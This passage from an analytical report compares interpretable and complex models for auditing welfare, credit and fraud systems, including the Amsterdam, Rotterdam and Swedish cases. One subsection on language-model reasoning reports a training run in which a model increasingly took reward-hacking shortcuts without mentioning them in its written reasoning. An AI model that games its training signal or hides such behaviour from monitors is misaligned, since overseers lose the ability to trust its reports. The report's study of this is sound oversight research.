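A benefits agency could adopt both remedies cheaply. Caseworkers could record their own view of a claim before they see its score, and the software could warn them about unusual claimants. Neither remedy depends on how complex the model is. The warning does require a way to identify unusual cases, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to do this.

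The "black box" in these experiments was the same kind of weighted sum with its weights hidden, so the experiments do not compare simple models with truly complex ones. They show that reading a formula can make people worse at judging individual cases. But reading the weights also helped the researchers design a test case that the model would get wrong, because they could see that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. Looking for a type of case that the model gets wrong is much closer to an auditor's job than estimating one price after another, and the visible formula helped with that search.

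### Tests with people who work in schools and property

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) used different types of model and recruited people with some relevant experience: 168 Americans who worked in primary or secondary education and 168 who worked in property rental and leasing. The first group saw models that predicted which Portuguese pupils would fail their final year, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The second group saw models that predicted which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect.

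Each participant worked with one interpretable model and one black box, in random order. The interpretable model was either a linear regression, shown as a formula, or a decision tree, shown as a diagram. The black box was a random forest, and some participants also received an explanation of its individual predictions. Everyone got a short description of each model and a chart of its most important inputs. They then predicted the model's output for one pupil or house, named its most important input overall, and rated how well they understood the system.

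Participants did about equally well with interpretable and black-box models on both tasks, with no statistically significant differences. On average, they predicted outputs best with the random forest. The decision tree was worst for identifying the most important input, because many people chose the question at the top or bottom of the diagram, even though the chart of important inputs showed otherwise.

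Participants also found the interpretable models more confusing. In the education study, 53% of the people who saw the linear formula were classed as confused based on their ratings, compared with 27% for the decision tree, 38% for the random forest with explanations and 20% for the random forest without them. The last group was the least confused because it had less information to interpret. A vendor's evidence that users find a system clear is therefore weak evidence that they could find a fault in it.

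Bell and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the task of naming the most important input. Participants saw one pupil or house, and some named the input that mattered most in that case instead of the one that mattered most overall. Predicting the output was also easier than it sounds, since the answer was yes or no and the chart of important inputs gave everyone a strong clue.

To measure accuracy, Bell and colleagues assumed that the school or tax office could act on only a quarter of cases. The table gives the share of cases flagged correctly in each model's highest-ranked quarter.

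| Model | Pupils | Houses | Did participants see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 77% | 85% | No |
| Random forest | 70% | 78% | Yes |
| Logistic regression | 77% | 75% | No |
| Linear regression | 70% | 74% | Yes |
| Decision tree | 58% | 78% | Yes |

Bell and colleagues conclude that black-box models may be both the most accurate and the most explainable, but their results support this less clearly than it appears. XGBoost was the only black box that was clearly more accurate than every interpretable model, and only on the housing data, but participants never saw it. They saw a random forest, which was no more accurate than linear regression on the pupil data or the decision tree on the housing data. The study is better evidence for the narrower claim that a formula or diagram does not automatically make a model easier to use.

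### How an audit differs from these tasks

Most of the people in these experiments were not auditors, and they worked quickly. Bell and colleagues' participants spent about nine or ten minutes on the whole survey and answered only one question of each kind per model. Their answers had no real consequences, and the teachers did not know the pupils. An auditor may spend weeks on one model, run it on thousands of cases and plot how its outputs change.

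Training could make a visible formula more useful. An auditor who knows that a decision tree's first question may not be its most important one will not make the most common mistake in Bell and colleagues' study. But an expert caseworker who handles fifty claims a day might still be distracted in the way Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found. We can't tell from their experiments, because all the participants were laypeople.

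Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues found in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (2020) that researchers had developed most explanation methods on standard datasets, without a clear use or user in mind. Even experiments with people often rely on stand-in tasks, such as guessing a model's output. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers doubt whether success at such tasks predicts good decisions.

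A more direct test of auditing would give trained reviewers enough time to examine a model with planted faults, such as a rule that uses nationality only for self-employed claimants over sixty. The experimenter would count the faults the reviewers found by reading the model, using explanations, or querying it from outside. Neither Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues nor Bell and colleagues ran such a test, so their results are a reason to check how caseworkers use a readable model, but they are weak evidence on whether an auditor should ask for one.

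### How SHAP divides a score

The explanations in Bell and colleagues' study came from SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a feature-attribution tool. SHAP takes the difference between one person's score and a comparison score, called the baseline, and divides it among the inputs that produced the person's score.

The method comes from game theory, where the Shapley value is a way of sharing a team's winnings among its players. The players join the team one at a time, and each receives whatever their arrival adds. Since the amount may depend on who is already there, the calculation goes through every possible order and takes the average. In SHAP the players are inputs, and "joining" means changing from the baseline's value to the person's own value. The amount credited to input $j$ in a model with $n$ inputs is

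$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big(\text{score after } j \text{ joins} - \text{score before } j \text{ joins}\big)$$

Suppose a benefits score depends on only two facts:

| | Has not moved recently | Has moved recently |
|---|---|---|
| No children | 10 | 20 |
| Children | 14 | 44 |

A recent move adds 10 points for someone without children and 30 for someone with children. The extra 20 points are the interaction between the two facts. If the baseline is a claimant with no recent move and no children, explaining the score of 44 means dividing 34 points between the two facts.

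1. If the move joins before the children, the score rises from 10 to 20 and then to 44. The move receives 10 points and the children 24.
2. If the children join before the move, the score rises from 10 to 14 and then to 44. The children receive 4 points and the move 30.
3. On average, the move receives 20 points and the children 14.

Each fact gets its own effect plus half of the interaction. The amounts always add up to the full difference, so an auditor who reads that the move accounts for 20 points may assume that the claimant would have scored 24 without it, when she would have scored 14. The amounts also do not show that the facts interact, because a model in which a move always added 20 points and children always added 14 would produce the same explanation.

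The division also depends on the baseline. The table below shows four explanations of the same claimant's score of 44. The last row compares her with all claimants, assuming that a quarter have moved, 40% have children, and moving is unrelated to having children.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Points credited to the move | Points credited to the children |
|---|---|---|---|
| No move, no children | 10 | 20 | 14 |
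| Children, no move | 14 | 30 | 0 |
| Move, no children | 20 | 0 | 24 |
| Average of all claimants | 16.1 | 18 | 9.9 |

All the rows are correct, but each explains why she scored higher than a different group, such as other parents or other people who had moved. An agency that can choose the baseline can make either parenthood or the move look like the main reason, or make one of them disappear. A rule that requires an explanation should therefore specify the baseline.

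American lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, but they have some choice in how they identify those reasons. Official guidance allows them to compare an applicant with people who only just passed or with the average of all applicants, or to use another method that gives similar results. Two lenders could use the same model and still give the same person different reasons.

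The number of input orders to try rises from two with two inputs to about 2.4 quintillion with twenty. SHAP software therefore relies on shortcuts and approximations, so its results for a large model may differ from the exact values. An organisation that wants to hide something can also build its model so that such tools give misleading explanations.

### Tests of explanation tools on credit models

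*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) tested whether SHAP and similar tools identify what matters in credit models. Stanford researchers and FinRegLab, an American nonprofit that tests financial technology, ran the study jointly. Two of the researchers, Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, also designed the game between a regulator and a lender.

The team fitted four models to American credit reports. A logistic regression and a small neural network, each with 44 inputs, had AUCs of 0.82 and 0.80. An XGBoost model and a larger neural network, each with 652 inputs, had AUCs of 0.87 and 0.86. Even the two simpler models used many more inputs than a points card would.

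The study counted an applicant as rejected if the XGBoost model put their chance of default above 10%. Five technology companies and the researchers then used explanation tools to name the four inputs that had contributed most to each of 3,000 rejections. They produced nine sets of explanations, six with SHAP and three with LIME, which fits a linear model to the complex model's outputs for cases similar to the applicant's.

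Nobody knew the true reasons for each rejection, so the researchers measured faithfulness indirectly. In the neighbour test, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values for the four named inputs. If those inputs explained the rejection, the model should usually reject the neighbour too. In the change test, they altered the four inputs in the applicant's favour and recorded how far the predicted chance of default fell. They also ran both tests on four randomly chosen inputs to see whether the tools did better than chance.

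| How the four inputs were chosen | Neighbours accepted, logistic regression | Neighbours accepted, complex models | Change in predicted default, logistic regression | Change in predicted default, complex models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest amounts against the applicant (four sets) | 9% | 4% | −7 points | −4 points |
| SHAP, all six sets | 8% | 9% | −5 points | −3 points |
| LIME (three sets) | 18% | 28% | −12 points | +1 point |
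| At random | 27% | 33% | +1 point | 0 points |

Whether explanations were worse for complex models depended on the tool. LIME's were much worse. For the complex models, the features it chose were only slightly better than random in the neighbour test, and changing them did not reduce the predicted risk. This is probably because LIME approximates a model with straight lines, which suits logistic regression better than boosted trees.

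The best SHAP explanations performed well. In the neighbour test, they were more faithful to the complex models than to the logistic regression. In the change test, altering the inputs they listed had a smaller effect on the complex models, partly because any four inputs matter less when there are 652.

The results also depended on how people used SHAP. Four of the six sets listed the inputs that most raised the applicant's predicted risk. The other two ranked inputs by the size of their effect in either direction, so they could include facts that counted in the applicant's favour. Judging by the averages for the complex models, about a fifth of the neighbours were accepted with these two sets, compared with 4% for the other four. A supervisor who asks only whether a lender uses SHAP would miss this difference.

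Even faithful explanations left out a lot. When the researchers changed the four named inputs in a complex model, at most 15% of the rejected applicants moved below the 10% threshold. The companies also looked for realistic changes that would get an applicant accepted within a year, but for complex models they often succeeded only with many changes or implausibly large ones. A rejected borrower could therefore act on all four accurate reasons and still be turned down.

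The tools also agreed less about complex models. On average, any two of the four better SHAP sets shared 2.4 of their four inputs for the logistic regression and 1.8 for the complex models. For LIME, the overlap fell from 1.1 to 0.3. Some of the disagreement was superficial, because a model with 652 inputs may have separate inputs for payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late. When the researchers grouped inputs by the kind of information they contained, the better SHAP sets agreed on 2.7 categories for the logistic regression and 2.3 for the complex models.

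Blattner, Stark and colleagues also examined whether tools could help lenders reduce differences between ethnic groups. Some tools identified inputs that accounted for much of the difference. But dropping a few of these inputs, as companies advised, did not significantly improve fairness and made the models much less accurate. Automated searches for models that were both fair and accurate worked better. No tool was best for every regulatory purpose, which is consistent with the theoretical case for targeted explainers.

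The study is strong evidence that a good tool can pick out relevant inputs even in a model with hundreds of them. It can't show that the tools found the most important inputs, because it compared the tools only with each other, with random choices and with closely correlated inputs. It also didn't test whether people could use the explanations to find a fault. Bell and colleagues' results suggest that this is a separate problem, since SHAP charts helped some of their participants and confused others.

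### Reasons that language models write

An agency might use a language model to read caseworkers' notes, recommend which claims to investigate and explain its recommendations in ordinary words. These explanations are easier to read than a SHAP chart, but they are more text from the same model, and nothing guarantees that they describe what produced the recommendations. To test them, researchers need cases where they have separate evidence of what the model did.

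Developers often train language models by scoring their answers, and a model may learn shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. In October 2026, Google reported that it had accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during a training run (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures. The run was small and was not part of any model that Google released.

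The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking when it was probably growing. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

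One small run can't establish how often this happens in other models. At the end of the run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts it took, so a reviewer could have caught many of them by reading its reasoning. But when the model mentioned no shortcut, that had become much weaker evidence that it hadn't taken one. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. An auditor who wants to rely on written reasons therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model, and can't learn that from the reasons themselves.

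Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning, and a model with more control is better able to leave things out. According to Cheng, Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro had more of this control than any model available in October 2026, but nobody knew this at its release because the relevant test did not yet exist.

An auditor can test a language model without relying on its written reasons, as with any other model, by changing one fact in a claimant's file and seeing whether the recommendation changes. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the auditor should repeat the test several times.

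## Cases of public agencies choosing between simple and complex models

Amsterdam and Rotterdam both built models to help staff decide which welfare cases to investigate. Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine with 15 inputs so that people could see how it reached its scores, while Rotterdam used boosted trees with 315 inputs. Journalists later obtained both models, so comparing the two cities comes closest to a field test of whether a readable model is easier to oversee. Sweden's social insurance agency kept its model secret, but outsiders still learned a good deal about it.

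### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can refer it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home. The investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases, according to a city official's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The article was part of a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and Lighthouse Reports. In 2019 the city started work on Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworker's first screening. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of investigations.

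Amsterdam had previously used a simple score called the Fraud Scorecard, which was more than twenty years old and counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. Anyone who reads such a scorecard can easily see that gender and neighbourhood can raise a person's risk score. The city eventually stopped using it.

Smart Check used facts such as the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender and nationality, as well as proxies for them such as postcodes. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

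In *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's entry on Smart Check, city officials stress that the model shows which data led to a flag. Neither this entry nor the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam compares Smart Check with a more complex model, so they don't show how much accuracy, if any, the city gave up. Amsterdam also used a complex model, a random forest, to find illegal holiday rentals. The register's *Enforcing illegal holiday rentals* entry justifies this choice partly on the grounds that a fairly complex algorithm can approximate reality closely.

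### Who examined Smart Check

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates, opposed it. The developers showed the council the inputs and the bias analysis in late 2021, and in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. Its members thought it was discriminatory to treat someone's year of birth as a sign of fraud. They also thought the use of personal data was disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and complained that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without democratic control. The developers removed age and some other inputs and continued the project.

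The council could make these objections from the list of inputs, without following the model's calculation, and an agency can publish such a list for boosted trees too. But the developers also had to explain their work to people without technical training, which is easier with one curve per input than with hundreds of trees.

Amsterdam gave journalists much deeper access, including its code, its documentation and several versions of the model, which they could test on made-up applicants. Privacy law kept the city from releasing real applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city instead ran the journalists' tests on its own computers and sent back counts of right and wrong flags. The counts divided applicants in eight ways, such as by gender or citizenship, across three datasets. The journalists had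 to trust the city's numbers, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results when it reran the analysis. Lighthouse Reports still considers the arrangement a possible template for auditing public algorithms without breaching privacy.

### What the bias tests found

The counts for the first version of the model show how much a verdict on fairness depends on the measure.

| Measure | Applicants without Dutch citizenship | Applicants with Dutch citizenship |
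|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

On the first three measures, the model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants, with a demographic parity gap of more than 18 percentage points. On the fourth, it disadvantaged Dutch applicants, whose flags were more often mistaken. The results differ because, by the city's own labels, a larger share of non-Dutch applications needed investigating. The figures imply about 60%, compared with 47% of Dutch applications. When groups differ this much, improving an imperfect model on one measure tends to make it worse on another.

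The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This was a decision about values that reading the model's curves could not have settled. The labels were also open to dispute because they came from past investigations and, as the city admitted, were partly subjective.

To test the first version, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then checked the flagged applications, and the results did not affect the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which few agencies do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag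 women and Dutch citizens.

The developers then tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to applicants with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones. They did the reverse among cases that had not deserved investigation. After this change, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of both groups.

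But parents were already more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and the reweighting widened the difference. The journalists found this because they asked for figures on parents. The city later said its own bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Kearns and colleagues studied this subgroup problem.

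### The pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023 the city piloted the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. The pilot ran from April to July according to the register, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with the model now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

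Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to outperform the old method in the final evaluation, with fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that the number of investigations mostly went up, while the chance that an investigation was justified barely changed. The model's accuracy was hard to judge partly because it had replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city had no caseworkers' decisions from the same months for comparison.

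The extra investigations probably happened because the cut-off suited the training data but was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the cases in the training data were labelled as worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have fixed this by raising the cut-off, but nobody has found an equally simple explanation for why the bias changed direction.

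Some of the gap may have been chance. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. Even if the model treated the sexes alike, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in six. If both error rates were twice as high, the gap would also double, and one at least that large would appear about one time in thirty. A pilot of this size could easily be too small to show whether the model was biased, and the city called the bias analysis inconclusive in its evaluation.

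In November 2023 de Zwart recommended ending the project, because it risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that its usefulness justified the risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot, although the project's manager had wanted another year of testing. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to relying on the caseworkers whose decisions it had found to be biased.

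Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had worked on Smart Check, later said it was perhaps unfortunate to have started with "one of the most complicated systems", although machine-learning researchers would consider its model, an EBM with 15 inputs, relatively simple.

### How Rotterdam chose boosted trees

Rotterdam's model scored about 30,000 people who were already receiving welfare, and each year the city reviewed the cases of the roughly 1,000 with the highest scores. City staff developed the model from 2016 with the consulting firm Accenture and a local university of applied sciences. According to the project team's draft report, Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), the team tried a single decision tree, a random forest, boosted trees, a regression and a genetic algorithm, and wrote code to pick the best. The team considered the hit rate the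 most useful measure, meaning the share of the highest-scoring people whose benefits turned out to be unlawful.

The team also recorded how much adding inputs improved its results. The table shows the best results on cases from 2007 to 2015, about half of which were unlawful.

| Data | Inputs (approximate) | Correct predictions | Hit rate, top 500 | Hit rate, top 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | 50 | 63% | 78% | 62% |
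| More structured records added | 400 | 68% | 90% | 68% |
| Word counts from caseworkers' notes added | 1,800 | 68% | 89% | 69% |

The extra structured records improved the predictions, but the word counts did not, even though they more than quadrupled the number of inputs. The team thought better text analysis might help later, but advised the city to make full use of its structured data first.

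Developers found a fault in an early version of Rotterdam's model for detecting unlawful benefit payments because they could read one of its rules. The rule linked living in places such as Breda or Suriname to a much higher chance of receiving benefits unlawfully. Only Rotterdam residents are entitled to the city's benefits, so it would not have paid anyone with such an address on file. Investigators had almost certainly entered the real addresses after catching people. This rule was too odd to miss, but the developers warned that the same error could be hidden in other fields. They rebuilt the data using only what the city had known before each investigation.

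In the spring of 2017, investigators reviewed 151 people with high scores and 101 people chosen at random, without knowing who was in which group. They ended or reclaimed benefits for 40.4% of the high-scoring group and 30.7% of the random group. The team concluded that the model worked, but a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. The evidence was stronger for cases in which the city ended benefits altogether, which made up 22.5% of the high-scoring group and 8.9% of the random group.

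Even so, an earlier campaign that simply targeted men living in other people's households had ended 23.5% of the benefits it reviewed. The comparison is rough because the campaigns took place under different conditions, but it casts some doubt on the value of a model with hundreds of inputs. The high-scoring group also contained unusually many people who had just left welfare for work or study. The team suspected that the model was unintentionally predicting who would soon find a job.

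### What Rotterdam's audit office criticised

Rotterdam's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, reviewed the city's use of algorithms in 2021. In its report, *gekleurde technologie*, the office criticised the city for having no full list of its algorithms and nobody with overall responsibility for them. The city also did not evaluate whether they worked better than older methods. For the welfare model, the auditors could not trace how the city had made its ethical choices, and citizens could not tell what part the algorithm had played in their selection. The auditors also warned that one input, low literacy, could act as a proxy and lead to biased results.

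All of these problems could occur with a points card. The auditors complained mainly about missing records and unclear responsibilities, and they would have done so even if the city had used a single short decision tree.

Rotterdam accepted all six of the audit office's recommendations. It paused the model that year, after the audit, according to a WIRED article republished by the Pulitzer Center. The city has said that its own tests also found bias it could not remove. Its July governance plan (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2021) provided for hiring an algorithm expert and setting up an advisory board, which suggests that the city had been short of expertise. The audit office reviewed the subject again some years later and was much less critical, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico’s AI*.

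### What journalists learned from the model itself

Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the Rotterdam files. The city first released its training code, list of inputs and evaluations, and later the model it had used in 2020 and 2021. This version had 500 trees with up to nine questions each. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally included it in the source code of some charts.

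Because the journalists had the model and the data, they could test the effect of one fact about a person at a time. For gender, they made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be placed in the high-risk group. Using the same method, they found that people who spoke Dutch poorly were 2.2 times as likely to be placed there as people who spoke it well.

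The journalists also separated the direct effect of a fact from the effect of other facts correlated with it. Parents appeared in the high-risk group about 1.7 times as often as their share of the data would suggest. When the journalists changed the data to make everyone a parent of one child, the figure was 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from other facts about parents, such as having been in a relationship.

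For these tests the journalists used the model as a black box that they could run as often as they liked, so its 500 trees did not hinder them. Complexity did limit their tests of combinations of facts, because there were too many to try. They used interviews with welfare recipients to choose a few profiles to test. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged. Other combinations may have raised the chance of being flagged just as much without anyone noticing.

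The data and documents revealed further faults. Age influenced the score far more than any other factor, and being young raised it, yet the training data included only 52 people under 27. A representative sample of the same size would have included about 880. Many people had the code "0" for their language, which made a high score more likely, and the city could not say what the code meant. The city's source code included a script to test for bias, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

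The journalists could not find out whether the model was wrong more often about some groups than others, because the city withheld the results of past investigations on privacy grounds. Amsterdam had supplied this information. For answering this question, access to the results mattered more than whether the model was readable.

van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that people could have identified Rotterdam's biases before the city used the model, by examining the categories in its data and their history. A reader of the input list would certainly have been suspicious of some twenty facts about language and of caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. But the list alone does not reveal the size of an effect, or always its direction. Turkish speakers, for example, turned out to be under-represented in the high-risk group.

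### Explaining a score to the person concerned

The strongest argument against Rotterdam's boosted trees is that the city could not have given a resident a meaningful reason for a review. El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023) considered this problem in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, writing as an independent committee for the nonprofit Algorithm Audit. Two of the five members worked for ombudsmen. The committee thought the city could only have told a resident that a certain number of trees had selected him because of his age and a certain number because of his housing. With a simpler method, the city could have said it had selected him because his age fell between two limits and he lived in a certain type of home. He could then have disputed the facts or the rule.

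The committee therefore advises cities to use less complex methods, such as logistic regression. The best SHAP explanations in the American credit tests did somewhat better than the committee's description of boosted trees suggests, but the lists they produced were still so incomplete that a resident would struggle to use one to contest a score. The advice is not binding, and the committee does not consider a simple method sufficient. It rules out sex, postcode and low literacy as reasons for a review whatever the method, and warns that profiles drawn up by hand can also discriminate.

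Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues at Delft University of Technology (2026) reached a similar conclusion about whole systems in *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*. They studied a black-box model that a major Dutch city had used to detect welfare fraud. The description fits Rotterdam's model. Using methods from safety engineering, which look for hazards across an organisation and not only in one component, they identified five types of hazard. They found that several major hazards would have remained if the city had used an interpretable model. They analysed what could have gone wrong and did not count actual harms, but Amsterdam's experience is consistent with their analysis.

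### Sweden's secret model

Försäkringskassan, the Swedish social insurance agency, used machine learning from 2013 to choose which benefit claims to check. Its model gave risk scores to parents who claimed benefits for time off work to care for a sick child, and a high score triggered an investigation. The agency would not explain how the model worked, arguing that people could use the details to avoid detection. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the model was simple or complex.

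Journalists could still measure the results of the Swedish welfare authority's model. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* describes a November 2024 investigation by Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet. They found that the model disproportionately and wrongly flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and people without degrees. It was also poor at finding men and rich people who had committed fraud.

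A reviewer can reach findings like these without seeing the model, knowing only whom it flagged and who had actually broken the rules. But the reviewer can't establish the cause without the model. The agency might have used sex as an input, or the model might have relied on something that differs between men and women, such as working hours, and these faults need different fixes. The agency's fear of gaming would justify secrecy only about facts that claimants can easily change, as Cofone and Strandburg argue, and claimants can't change their foreign background.

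The Swedish data protection authority opened an inquiry in June 2025, and the agency stopped using the model during the inquiry. In November the authority closed the case because the risks had ceased, so it never ruled on whether the model was lawful. The agency told Computer Weekly that it had stopped to assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act. The agency had no plans to bring the model back, because employers now send it records of absences, which it expects to be fairly accurate. It may therefore be able to check directly whether a parent was at work instead of predicting which parents are likely to cheat.

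### Complexity, secrecy and lack of staff

Reviewers needed different things to find the various faults in these models.

| Fault | Place | What reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| More wrong flags for some groups | Amsterdam, Sweden | Who received a flag and who deserved one |
| Higher scores when only sex or language changes | Rotterdam | The ability to run the model on cases of their choice |
| Age used as a sign of fraud | Amsterdam | A list of inputs |
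| Addresses entered after the investigation | Rotterdam | A rule that the developers could read |
| No record of ethical choices | Rotterdam | The project's documents |

The fault with the addresses was the only one found by reading what the model had learned. Having a readable model also helped Amsterdam explain its plans to welfare recipients, and would have helped Rotterdam explain individual scores. Finding the other faults depended more on the agency's willingness to share data than on the type of model.

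Secrecy was the main obstacle to oversight in Sweden. In Rotterdam, auditors found missing records and unclear responsibilities, and the journalists who followed them waited nearly two years for the files. The model's complexity also caused problems there, mainly in understanding the effects of combinations of facts and in explaining results to residents. Amsterdam had a readable model and an unusually open administration. Its difficulties were a small pilot, disputed labels and disagreement over whether the city should profile welfare applicants at all.

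France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its welfare model for bias. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions did test a model that vets Universal Credit payments. Computer Weekly reports that in February 2024 the department found statistically significant disparities for every protected characteristic it analysed, including age, disability and nationality. The public learned of the results only through a freedom of information request.

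These cases are a poor guide to how often public models go wrong. Journalists pick systems they suspect of doing harm, so models that work well get less attention, whether they are readable or complex. Other differences between the Dutch cities also weaken the comparison between them. Amsterdam screened new applications, while Rotterdam reviewed existing benefits. Amsterdam also did most of its work after a national scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. The government resigned over it in 2021, which gave Amsterdam's officials strong reasons for caution whatever model they used. Neither city tested a readable model against a complex one on the same new cases.

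When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it also gave up a kind of scrutiny that is hard to apply to people. An auditor can change one fact about an applicant, such as sex, and rerun the model, but cannot ask a caseworker to judge the same applicant again as if that fact were different. The city has promised a report on bias in its caseworkers' decisions, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

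## Court rulings and laws that restrict models nobody can explain

Amsterdam and Rotterdam chose to stop using their welfare models. In Europe, courts and legislatures have also begun to rule out models on the grounds that nobody could properly review the results. This is evidence that the need for review limits which models an agency can use. But judges and lawmakers have objected not only to complexity but also to secrecy, decisions given without reasons, and rules that change without anyone's approval.

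*Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law* (Biltgen, 2024) describes an early case in which Spain turned away two Algerians who were married to Spanish citizens. Biltgen is a judge at the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled on the case in 2006. Spain's only ground was that German authorities had entered alerts about the two people in a shared European database, without giving reasons. The court held that Spain could not refuse them automatically and should have checked whether they posed a serious threat. The refusals involved no predictive model, only a simple check for an alert, but the Spanish officials did not know why the alerts had been entered.

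### France's duty to explain

French law had barred public services from making fully automated decisions about individuals since 1978. In 2018 parliament relaxed the ban, and senators asked France's constitutional court to strike down the change. They argued that some algorithms revise their own rules, so an agency might not know which rules it had applied to someone. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld the law on conditions that limit which algorithms an agency can use.

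Under paragraph 69 of the Conseil constitutionnel's decision, an algorithm may assess a person's case only by rules and criteria that the agency has set in advance. Paragraph 71 requires the agency to have enough control over the algorithm, and any changes to it, to explain to the person in detail, and in a form they can understand, how it handled their case. The Conseil concluded that an algorithm that can revise its own rules must not be the sole basis for a decision about an individual unless the agency controls and validates the revisions.

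A benefits agency whose boosted-tree model is refitted automatically every night would break this rule if the new version took effect without anyone checking it. The agency could comply by freezing the model and approving each update. The decision doesn't limit the number of inputs or trees.

It is less clear whether a frozen model with 500 trees meets the duty to explain. No claimant could understand a detailed account of all the model's 1,500 questions. A list of the four most important factors would be understandable, but even accurate lists of this kind left out a lot in the American credit tests. Someone could also argue that the fitting software, not the agency, set the rules. The agency could reply that it had examined and adopted the rules before using them, and that paragraph 71 requires an explanation of one person's case, not of the whole model. The decision does not settle the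 matter, so it does not plainly exclude a large fixed model.

Paragraph 70 sets a separate rule about secrecy. French law lets agencies withhold information to protect interests such as national defence, public security and the detection of offences. An agency must not base a decision solely on an algorithm if disclosing how the algorithm works would harm one of these interests. A four-input points card would fail this test if the agency kept it secret to stop people gaming it, while a published model with hundreds of trees could pass.

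Under the same paragraph, if someone appeals to the agency, the agency must reconsider the case without relying solely on the algorithm. A judge can also order the agency to disclose the algorithm's characteristics. The agency cannot decide a case solely with an algorithm that uses sensitive data, such as health records or ethnic origin.

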